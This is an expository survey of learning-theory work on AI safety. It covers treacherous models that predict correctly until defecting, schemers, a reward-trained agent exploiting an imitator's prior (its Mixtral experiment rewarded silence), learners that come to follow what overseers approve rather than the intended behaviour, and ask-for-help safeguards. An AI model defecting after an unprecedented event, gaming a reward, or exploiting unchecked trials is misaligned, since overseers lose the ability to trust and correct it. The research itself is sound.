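Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the labels. The target and its simpler rival both gave every label so far a probability of 1, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. If a hypothesis with an L-bit description has prior weight 2^-L, a rival whose description is b bits shorter has 2^b times the target's weight. With a 10-bit advantage and no other surviving hypotheses, posterior sampling picks the rival 99.9% of the time, however many labels have fit both.

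A single label on a case where the target and a rival disagree removes the rival, whatever its weight, so rivals add fairly few mistakes to a weighted vote. If the surviving rivals together have R times the target's weight, the vote makes at most log2(1 + R) more mistakes, which is about 100 when R is 2^100. For the simplest-consistent learner, the limit grows with R. But the first case on which the target and a rival disagree may come up when a mistake would be disastrous, and a learner that must avoid every mistake is in a much worse position.

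### A hundred bits in a trillion

The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Paul Christiano argued about the size of this ratio in the comments on Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The algorithm in the post, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), imitates a human demonstrator and queries the demonstrator when its leading hypotheses disagree. Cohen and Christiano were worried about treacherous models, hypotheses that predict the demonstrator correctly until a wrong prediction would serve some other goal.

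Christiano began with a difficult case that has 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and 1,024 decisions. On one decision, all 1,023 wrong hypotheses imply the same catastrophic action, and only the correct one implies a different action. On each of the other decisions, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest, which imply the right action. The learner therefore sees one hypothesis disagree with the rest every time and can't tell when that hypothesis is correct, so it has to ask about all 1,024 decisions. A weighted vote would make at most 10 mistakes, but one of them would be the catastrophe.

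Cohen agreed, but thought real data would rarely look like this. Most hypotheses that outweigh the truth would mispredict an ordinary paragraph of text, so early labels would remove them in large groups, and treacherous models would matter only later. From then on, Cohen expected the number of questions to grow at most in proportion to the treacherous models' total weight divided by the target's, and considered that acceptable.

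Christiano thought the ratio could be very large, because it grows exponentially with the difference in length. If models are a trillion bits long, he wrote, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended one to need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That difference is only one ten-billionth of the total length, but it gives a ratio of 2^100, or about 10^30. Asking 2^100 questions at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm whose requirements also depend on this ratio, and Christiano again gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more.

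Cohen pointed out that a single rival with 2^100 times the target's weight still takes only one question to refute. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the target, there must be about 2^100 treacherous models no longer than the target, because bits can be added to the short one. The number of questions needed to refute them depends on what the added bits do. If the bits are padding, all the versions behave identically and one question refutes them all. But if the bits encode when the model departs from the target's behaviour, each version can depart at a different time, and the learner may need a separate question for each.

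Cohen also argued that some moments offer a treacherous model far more influence than others, so many models would depart at the same time and one question would remove them all. Christiano replied that a moment when the learner is almost certain to ask is a poor time to depart, so capable models would use other moments. But the prior includes a version for every departure time that the extra bits can express, whether or not any model chooses well. If the 100-bit gap exists, this makes Christiano's worry hard to dismiss.

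### Is the honest part shorter than the whole?

Cohen's best guess was that the gap has the opposite sign, with the treacherous model longer than the correct one. To predict correctly most of the time, a treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do, and it also has to decide when to predict something else. The part that works out what the demonstrator would do should therefore be shorter than the whole model.

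This argument holds for a program that spells out each of its parts, because deleting the departure rule leaves a shorter program. Christiano objected that a part can take more bits to specify than the whole. A short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, so the long program is part of the computation even though it doesn't appear in the short program's text.

But we can also describe the long program indirectly, by running the short one until it produces the part we want and then running only that part. Up to a small constant, this gives

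K(target) ≤ K(rival) + bits needed to locate the honest part.

If the short program generates only one other program, "the program it generates" is enough to identify that program. At the other extreme, a few lines of code can run every possible program in turn. Picking out the target from among them then takes about as many bits as writing it from scratch.

A 100-bit gap is therefore possible only if the honest part takes roughly 100 bits to locate. This is a weak condition, since 100 bits is only about 13 characters of text. In a model that plans towards a goal, the honest part might be its internal estimate of what the demonstrator would do, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to locate that estimate in a trillion-bit model. The departure rule might also be very short, because the model could use its goal and its knowledge of the world to work out when to depart. So we can't determine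 even the sign of the gap from the argument about parts and wholes.

Christiano added that if Cohen's argument worked, developers could just use the simplest model that fits. Cohen said he expected this, and was working on safeguards in case he was wrong.

Christiano thought Cohen's view was clearly wrong for a learner with unlimited computation, because of an argument that Xu sets out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings may evolve and take control of the program's output. They could output correct predictions about our world for a while, and then wrong ones that serve their own ends.

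Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that these beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over worlds worth influencing, and that a program that sampled from that distribution directly, without simulating any beings, should be shorter. But the direct program has to define "worth influencing", which the simulated beings could work out for themselves, so it isn't obvious which program is shorter. A learner that limits running time would exclude the simulated universe anyway.

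Cohen and Hutter also consider a neural network that contains an accurate imitator and a separate component that decides whether to use the imitator's output. In training, the right decision is always yes, so a constant would work just as well. They argue that further training should therefore replace the component with a constant or put its parameters to better use, but they say the argument isn't conclusive because it depends on the network's architecture.

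### How much a simpler goal could save

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a similar argument in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so training that favours simplicity could settle on the simplest of them. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions honestly, which might take more bits to specify.

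The argument depends on what "simple" means. It can mean the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, though that length varies with the language. Carlsmith mostly uses the number of parameters the network needs to encode the algorithm, since only a limited number are available during training. He warns against using "simpler" to mean merely "more probable beforehand", because simpler goals would then be more probable by definition.

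To estimate the possible saving, Carlsmith supposes that a trillion-parameter model has at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1% of its parameters for them. That allows about a million parameters per concept, so a goal that needed only one parameter would save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because otherwise it couldn't pass for an honest assistant. Once a model has a concept, its goal only has to point to that concept. If there are 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit address can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. It may save nothing, since a complicated concept doesn't necessarily need a longer address than a simple one. Scheming may also need extra parameters, for example to work out when to stop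 behaving well.

Carlsmith also doubts one of the argument's predictions. If training always found the simplest possible long-term goal, it might produce an AI that wanted to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never mattered in training. One could reply that training makes relevant goals easier to encode, but this would also help the intended goal. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but the difference may be very small.

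Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training favours simplicity. On the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses, and 50 extra parameters in a trillion would hardly improve performance. If training instead resembled posterior sampling with weights of 2^-K, being 50 bits simpler would multiply a rival's weight by about 10^15. Existing experiments on simplicity bias used much smaller networks and can't show whether a 50-bit difference would matter in a model with a trillion parameters.

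Schemers could also outweigh the target because there are so many of them. If every goal has a 50-bit address and half of the 2^50 goals would motivate scheming, those goals together have 2^49 times the weight of any single goal, even though no goal is simpler than any other. Carlsmith treats this as a separate "counting argument" and warns against confusing it with a claim about simplicity.

### Separating what people want from how they err

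No observation of behaviour can rule out a rival hypothesis that predicts the same behaviour in every situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that such rivals arise when an AI tries to infer what people want from what they do.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies the person's action in every situation, so p contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The AI already knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R from it.

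Suppose Ana wants to get fit but runs only on Saturdays and watches television on the other six evenings. The natural explanation is that R favours running and p includes a tendency to procrastinate.

Another reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever Ana does in a situation and 0 to every alternative. We can pair it with a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On Saturdays, running scores 1 and television 0, so the planner picks running. On other evenings the scores are reversed, so it picks television. This pair reproduces Ana's policy exactly and implies that she has never made a mistake. An AI that maximised R_π would try to keep her watching television six evenings a week.

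This pair is also nearly as simple as any pair that fits. Let c be a small number of bits that is enough either to apply a planner to a reward function or to build the degenerate pair from π. For any pair (p, R) that fits, applying p to R gives π, so the pair's complexity is at least K(π) − c. The degenerate pair's complexity is at most K(π) + c, so no pair that fits, including the correct one, can be more than 2c bits simpler.

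Reversing two signs gives an even worse rival. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π again. On this account, Ana wants to be unfit but is bad at it. The reversal adds only a few bits, so a simplicity prior gives the two accounts similar weights. An AI that accepted the reversed account would work against everything she wants.

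Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any language that can express the basic steps briefly. They also conjecture that the correct pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones, but they give only informal arguments for this. One is that a full account of Ana's biases would have to quantify many effects. For example, people's bids for goods can depend on an irrelevant number they have just seen, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

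This isn't decisive, because the effects already influence behaviour and so are already in π. The correct pair might even be the shortest way to generate π, just as physical laws and initial conditions might be the shortest way to generate a record of events. It would then be simpler than the degenerate pairs, but by at most 2c bits, and the reversed pair would be nearly as simple as the correct one.

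A learner that only predicts which answers an overseer will approve is unaffected, because all the pairs make the same predictions and choosing the wrong one never causes a mistake. The choice matters when an AI is supposed to pursue what people want without copying their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such an AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's preferences or reasoning that it can't derive from observation alone. These could be quite short. For instance, assuming that Ana is usually sincere when she says she wants to get fit would count against both rivals.

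### How a reward-seeking agent can exploit an imitator

A rival can cause trouble even when it has much less weight than the target. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent trained to maximise reward can exploit behaviour that an imitator gives only a small probability.

When developers train a language model with rewards, they usually penalise it for diverging from a base model that imitates human text. They measure this with the KL divergence (relative entropy), averaged over what the new model does. If the base model gives a behaviour a probability of q, a new model can behave that way every time with a divergence of ln(1/q). A divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is therefore enough to allow behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,026, and 20 nats is enough for 1 in 485 million.

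Such a budget would exclude anything that trusted people would never do, if their true probabilities served as the base. But a Bayesian imitator can't be certain what they would never do. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis ν about how the people behave, and any event E that hasn't happened yet. Let ν′ be a hypothesis that agrees with ν until E happens and then follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
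2. Describing ν′ takes at most Δ more bits than describing ν. These bits specify E, the reward, a search for a high-scoring policy and a number that the search needs as a threshold. The prior weight of ν′ is therefore at least 2^-Δ times that of ν.
3. Because E hasn't happened, ν and ν′ have made identical predictions, and the data haven't changed this ratio.
4. Summing over every ν, the imitator gives at least 2^-Δ of its weight to seeking reward after E. An agent can switch to that behaviour at a cost of at most Δ bits.

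If Δ were 100 bits, a budget of about 69 nats for the agent's entire lifetime would be enough. The imitator alone would almost never behave this way, but a reward-seeking agent has a reason to wait for a simple, unprecedented event and then do so. The required budget doesn't depend on how trustworthy the people are. More training data raises it only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

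The theorem applies to Solomonoff's ideal mixture, so they also tested part of the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated those replies more positive. They limited the total divergence over each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

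The agent learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the base model gave silence a high probability, so further silence used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that change, and the agent produced silence less reliably.

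GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Longer conversations spread the same budget over more tokens, but silence was about as common as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

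They didn't measure how often real teachers keep responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", but they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who did. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests.

The experiment's results support the narrower claim that a predictive model can assign simple, unhelpful behaviour enough probability for reward training to amplify it. They don't test the whole theorem, because no unprecedented event triggered the silence. Silence is also simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises reward.

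Cohen and colleagues suggest measuring divergence from the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. That imitator asks for help instead of giving weight to actions that any of its leading hypotheses rules out. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

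## Mistakes that are unseen, mislabelled or irreversible

The mistake bounds assume that the learner sees a correct label after every trial and can carry on after any mistake. But the overseers of a deployed assistant check only part of its work, sometimes approve the wrong answer, and can't always undo what it has done.

### Checking only some of the trials

A weaker version of the bound still holds with random spot checks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a learner sees the labels on about k of T trials, picked at random, its bound is T/k times the bound for k fully labelled trials.

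Suppose a learner predicts by weighted vote, each trial has a 1% chance of being checked, and the learner updates only on checked trials. The checks can reveal at most log2(1/w) mistakes, the usual limit. On average they reveal one mistake in 100, so the expected total is at most 100 × log2(1/w), or 2,000 mistakes for a 20-bit target and 500,000 for a 5,000-bit one.

The learner must not treat a lack of correction as approval. If it does, an unseen mistake has the same effect as a wrong label, which can permanently eliminate the target.

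Reviewers also need a reasonable chance of catching every kind of mistake. If they catch only one in 10,000 convincing invented citations, the limit for a 20-bit target rises to 200,000 mistakes, and if they never catch any, there is no limit.

### Feedback on the chosen action only

A user who rates an answer says nothing about the other answers the assistant could have given. Lattimore (2015) shows in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that a prior is much less useful with this kind of feedback. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of K actions and sees a noisy reward for that action alone. Its regret is the reward it misses by not picking the best action every time.

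If the learner could see every action's reward, favouring one action would raise the regret limit for the others only modestly. The limit over n trials would be of order √(n ln(1/w)), where w is the prior weight of the best action. With 11 actions and a million trials, and ignoring constant factors, equal weights give a limit of about 1,549 whichever action is best. Putting 99% of the weight on one action and splitting the rest equally lowers the limit to about 100 if the favoured action is best, and raises it to about 2,628 if another action is best.

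In the bandit problem, treating all actions equally gives each a limit of about 3,162. Lowering the limit to 100 for one action raises it to about 100,000 for at least one other. In general, a limit of B for one action forces a limit of order nK/B on another.

This happens because the learner has to try the other actions to find out about them, and each try loses reward if the favoured action is best. With noisy rewards, it takes about 1/ε² tries to detect a difference of ε. Each try loses ε, so the total loss is about 1/ε. If the learner may lose only B, shared among K − 1 other actions, it can't detect differences much smaller than (K − 1)/B. An action that is better by that amount may go unnoticed for all n trials, for a total loss of about n(K − 1)/B.

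Lattimore notes that the lower bound fails without noise, because trying an action once would then reveal its value. The bound therefore doesn't apply when ratings are consistent, although a learner told only "wrong" may still need many guesses to find the right answer.

### When wrong labels follow a pattern

Suppose the intended behaviour has a 20-bit description, but 1% of the overseer's labels contradict it. A rival hypothesis, which predicts what the overseer will approve, has a 100-bit description and fits every label. The learner uses the weighted majority algorithm with β = 1/2, so each mismatch with a label halves a hypothesis's weight, as adding one bit to its description would.

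After n labels, the target's weight is about 2^-(20 + n/100), while the rival's is still 2^-100. At 4,000 labels, the target has 2^40 times the rival's weight. At 8,000 the weights are equal, and at 9,000 the rival has 1,024 times the target's weight.

The mistake bound still holds, but it limits only disagreements with the labels. Because the rival never disagrees with them, the learner makes at most 240 recorded mistakes. If it then follows the rival for another million trials, it will do the wrong thing about 10,000 times, and the overseer will approve each time.

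A learner that penalises mismatches less only delays the switch to the rival. With β = 0.9, the target loses 0.152 bits per mismatch, and the rival overtakes it after about 52,600 labels. A well-calibrated Bayesian learner switches much sooner. If it assigns a 1% probability to each label disagreeing with the target, the target loses 0.0145 bits per match and 6.64 bits per mismatch, an average of 0.081 bits per label. The target's 80-bit lead lasts only about 990 labels. The learner is working correctly, because the rival predicts the labels better.

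Random labelling errors are much less dangerous than errors that follow a simple pattern, such as approving any confident answer on an obscure subject. No short rule predicts random errors, so a rival would have to list them. Recording which 1% of the labels are wrong takes about 0.081 bits per label, which cancels the rival's gain even with the calibrated learner.

When β = 1/2, reducing the error rate to 0.1% delays the switch until 80,000 labels. Carefully rechecking the cases where the target and the rival disagree would help more. If the rechecks gave the right label in more than half of those cases, the rival would lose weight faster than the target and never catch up. But the rechecks would have to be unpredictable, or a slightly longer rival could include a rule for when they happen.

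### When one mistake is too many

A mistake bound counts a misspelt name and a deleted patient database equally, though the deletion may matter more than all the other mistakes together. The bound also doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so the deletion could come last, after years of good service.

Trial and error can't solve this problem. Plaut and colleagues describe an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Many theoretical guarantees avoid the difficulty by measuring the agent's performance only against what is still possible in its current situation. An agent that has chosen the bad action then counts as performing perfectly, because nothing it does afterwards changes its reward.

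One proposed remedy is for the learner to ask a human before acting whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* works as follows:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the human demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
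2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose one kept hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2.

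As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. The chance that it ever drops the true hypothesis is at most α/w, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. Setting α to w/100 makes this chance at most 1%.

The guarantee on the number of questions is much weaker. If A is the number of actions, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have an expected sum of at most

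A × α^-3 × (24/w + 12).

Since α must be smaller than w, this bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. For a 20-bit demonstrator with two actions and α = w/100, it is about 6 × 10^31. The imitator may also never completely stop asking questions. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubed probabilities would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the bound can be improved.

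In their small simulation, the imitator did far better than this. It took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. A client who always wants a Michelin star, for example, leaves for good after a single recommendation without one. With about half a million hypotheses and α = 10^-14, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Only about three-eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations. The theoretical limit is about 10^50 if the hypotheses start with equal weights.

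The theory requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Developers also have to estimate w to choose α, and the paper offers no general way to do so.

### Asking less often

In the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post, Kosoy sketched a method that needs fewer questions if malign hypotheses, such as treacherous models, are rare. It assumes that the target has a prior weight of at least δ and that the malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. There are two possible actions, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty.

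The learner first discards every hypothesis with weight below δ. If all the remaining hypotheses agree, or if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, it acts without asking. The malign hypotheses can't create that margin alone, so the benign ones must favour the same action. They could still be wrong, but Kosoy assumes that following a benign majority is safe. A commenter questions a similar assumption, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

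At first, each question removes about half of the surviving weight, because the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal. After about log2(1/ε) questions, the surviving weight is close to ε. Each further question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so about ε/δ more questions are enough. With ε = 2^-30 and δ = 2^-40, the total is roughly 30 + 1,024 = 1,054 questions.

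Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for a deterministic human, but doubted that ε/δ would be small, as in the earlier dispute over treacherous models. For a human who acts partly at random, Christiano expected the number to grow with the square of the ratio, because a malign hypothesis could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error. In the example, 1,024 questions would become about a million.

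Christiano also objected to the amount of computation needed to run many hypotheses. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most likely hypothesis, and an efficient system would probably run just one most of the time. Running enough of them to detect disagreement could multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Another commenter replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If they all make the same mistake, the system detects no disagreement and doesn't ask a question.

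Finally, Christiano asked whether waiting for an answer is safe, since all the well-behaved systems might stop at the same time. In reply, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that works out how to organise the world, instead of deploying trillions of robots that might all need help at once. This would reduce the number of systems waiting for answers, but one system could still face an emergency that leaves no time to ask.

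### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that uses similarity between situations to decide when to ask a mentor what to do. On each trial, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees these probabilities and can learn only by asking the mentor. It aims to survive all T trials with nearly the same probability as the mentor, while asking on a share of trials that shrinks as T grows.

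They assume "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, but this isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help an agent predict it in the next. An agent that learns the answer for 1,000 sections and guesses in the others will choose the risky action on about 450,000 of a million trials. The average risk of that action is 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving all the trials is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly survive. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of trials is almost certain to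 cause a catastrophe eventually.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension. A weaker condition on the class is enough if the situations are sufficiently random. An ordinary online learner proposes an action, and the agent follows the proposal only if the mentor has already chosen that action in a very similar situation. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits the risk from each.

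The same reasoning works with a mistake bound based on prior weight. Suppose again that one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, there are two actions, and the extra risk is at most the distance between the current situation and the earlier case the agent relies on. Suppose also that the mentor's rule has a 20-bit description. A weighted vote that sees labels on a random 10% of a million trials then makes at most 200 mistakes on average. If the agent acts only within 0.00001 of a suitable earlier case, those mistakes add at most 0.2% to the total risk, and the agent asks at most about 300,000 questions. With a 5,000-bit rule, the limit on the added risk is 50%.

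If each situation takes ten numbers to describe instead of one, covering every situation at the same spacing could take about 10^50 questions. For n numbers, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the added risk falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants, n = 10 gives about 720,000 questions in a million trials.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change what they face next. It shows that if a method always keeps the total added risk below R, it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would have from the same starting point. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most (T + 1) × R. For R = 0.2% and a million steps, the bound is about 2,000 out of a possible million. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is somewhat slower than before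 but still close to T when n is large.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, a problem that is still unsolved. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the algorithm asks.

### Treating new events as dangerous

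*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a Bayesian agent a reason to avoid anything unprecedented. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has been getting good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The mentor also acts at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's strategies.

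To see why this works, suppose a simple event E hasn't happened yet. Hypotheses in which E leads to a permanent reward of −L keep about 2^-K(E) of the weight, by the same reasoning that showed how a reward-seeking agent can exploit an imitator. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, this is enough weight to stop the agent from being the first to cause E.

But L has to double for each extra bit in the description of E, and the limit on the number of times the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L. That limit is L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is the prior weight of the true environment and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. Even if we ignore C, the limit for a 20-bit environment with γ = 0.99 is about 1.4 million handovers for a 10-bit event and about 1.5 trillion for a 30-bit event. The method is therefore practical only for catastrophes with very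 short descriptions.

No computer can run the ideal agent. It avoids harmless new events as well as harmful ones, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

If no mentor is available, the learner can sometimes do nothing instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain and already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. When situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per trial can fall towards zero. This is impossible when every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent cannot safely find out where acting would help.
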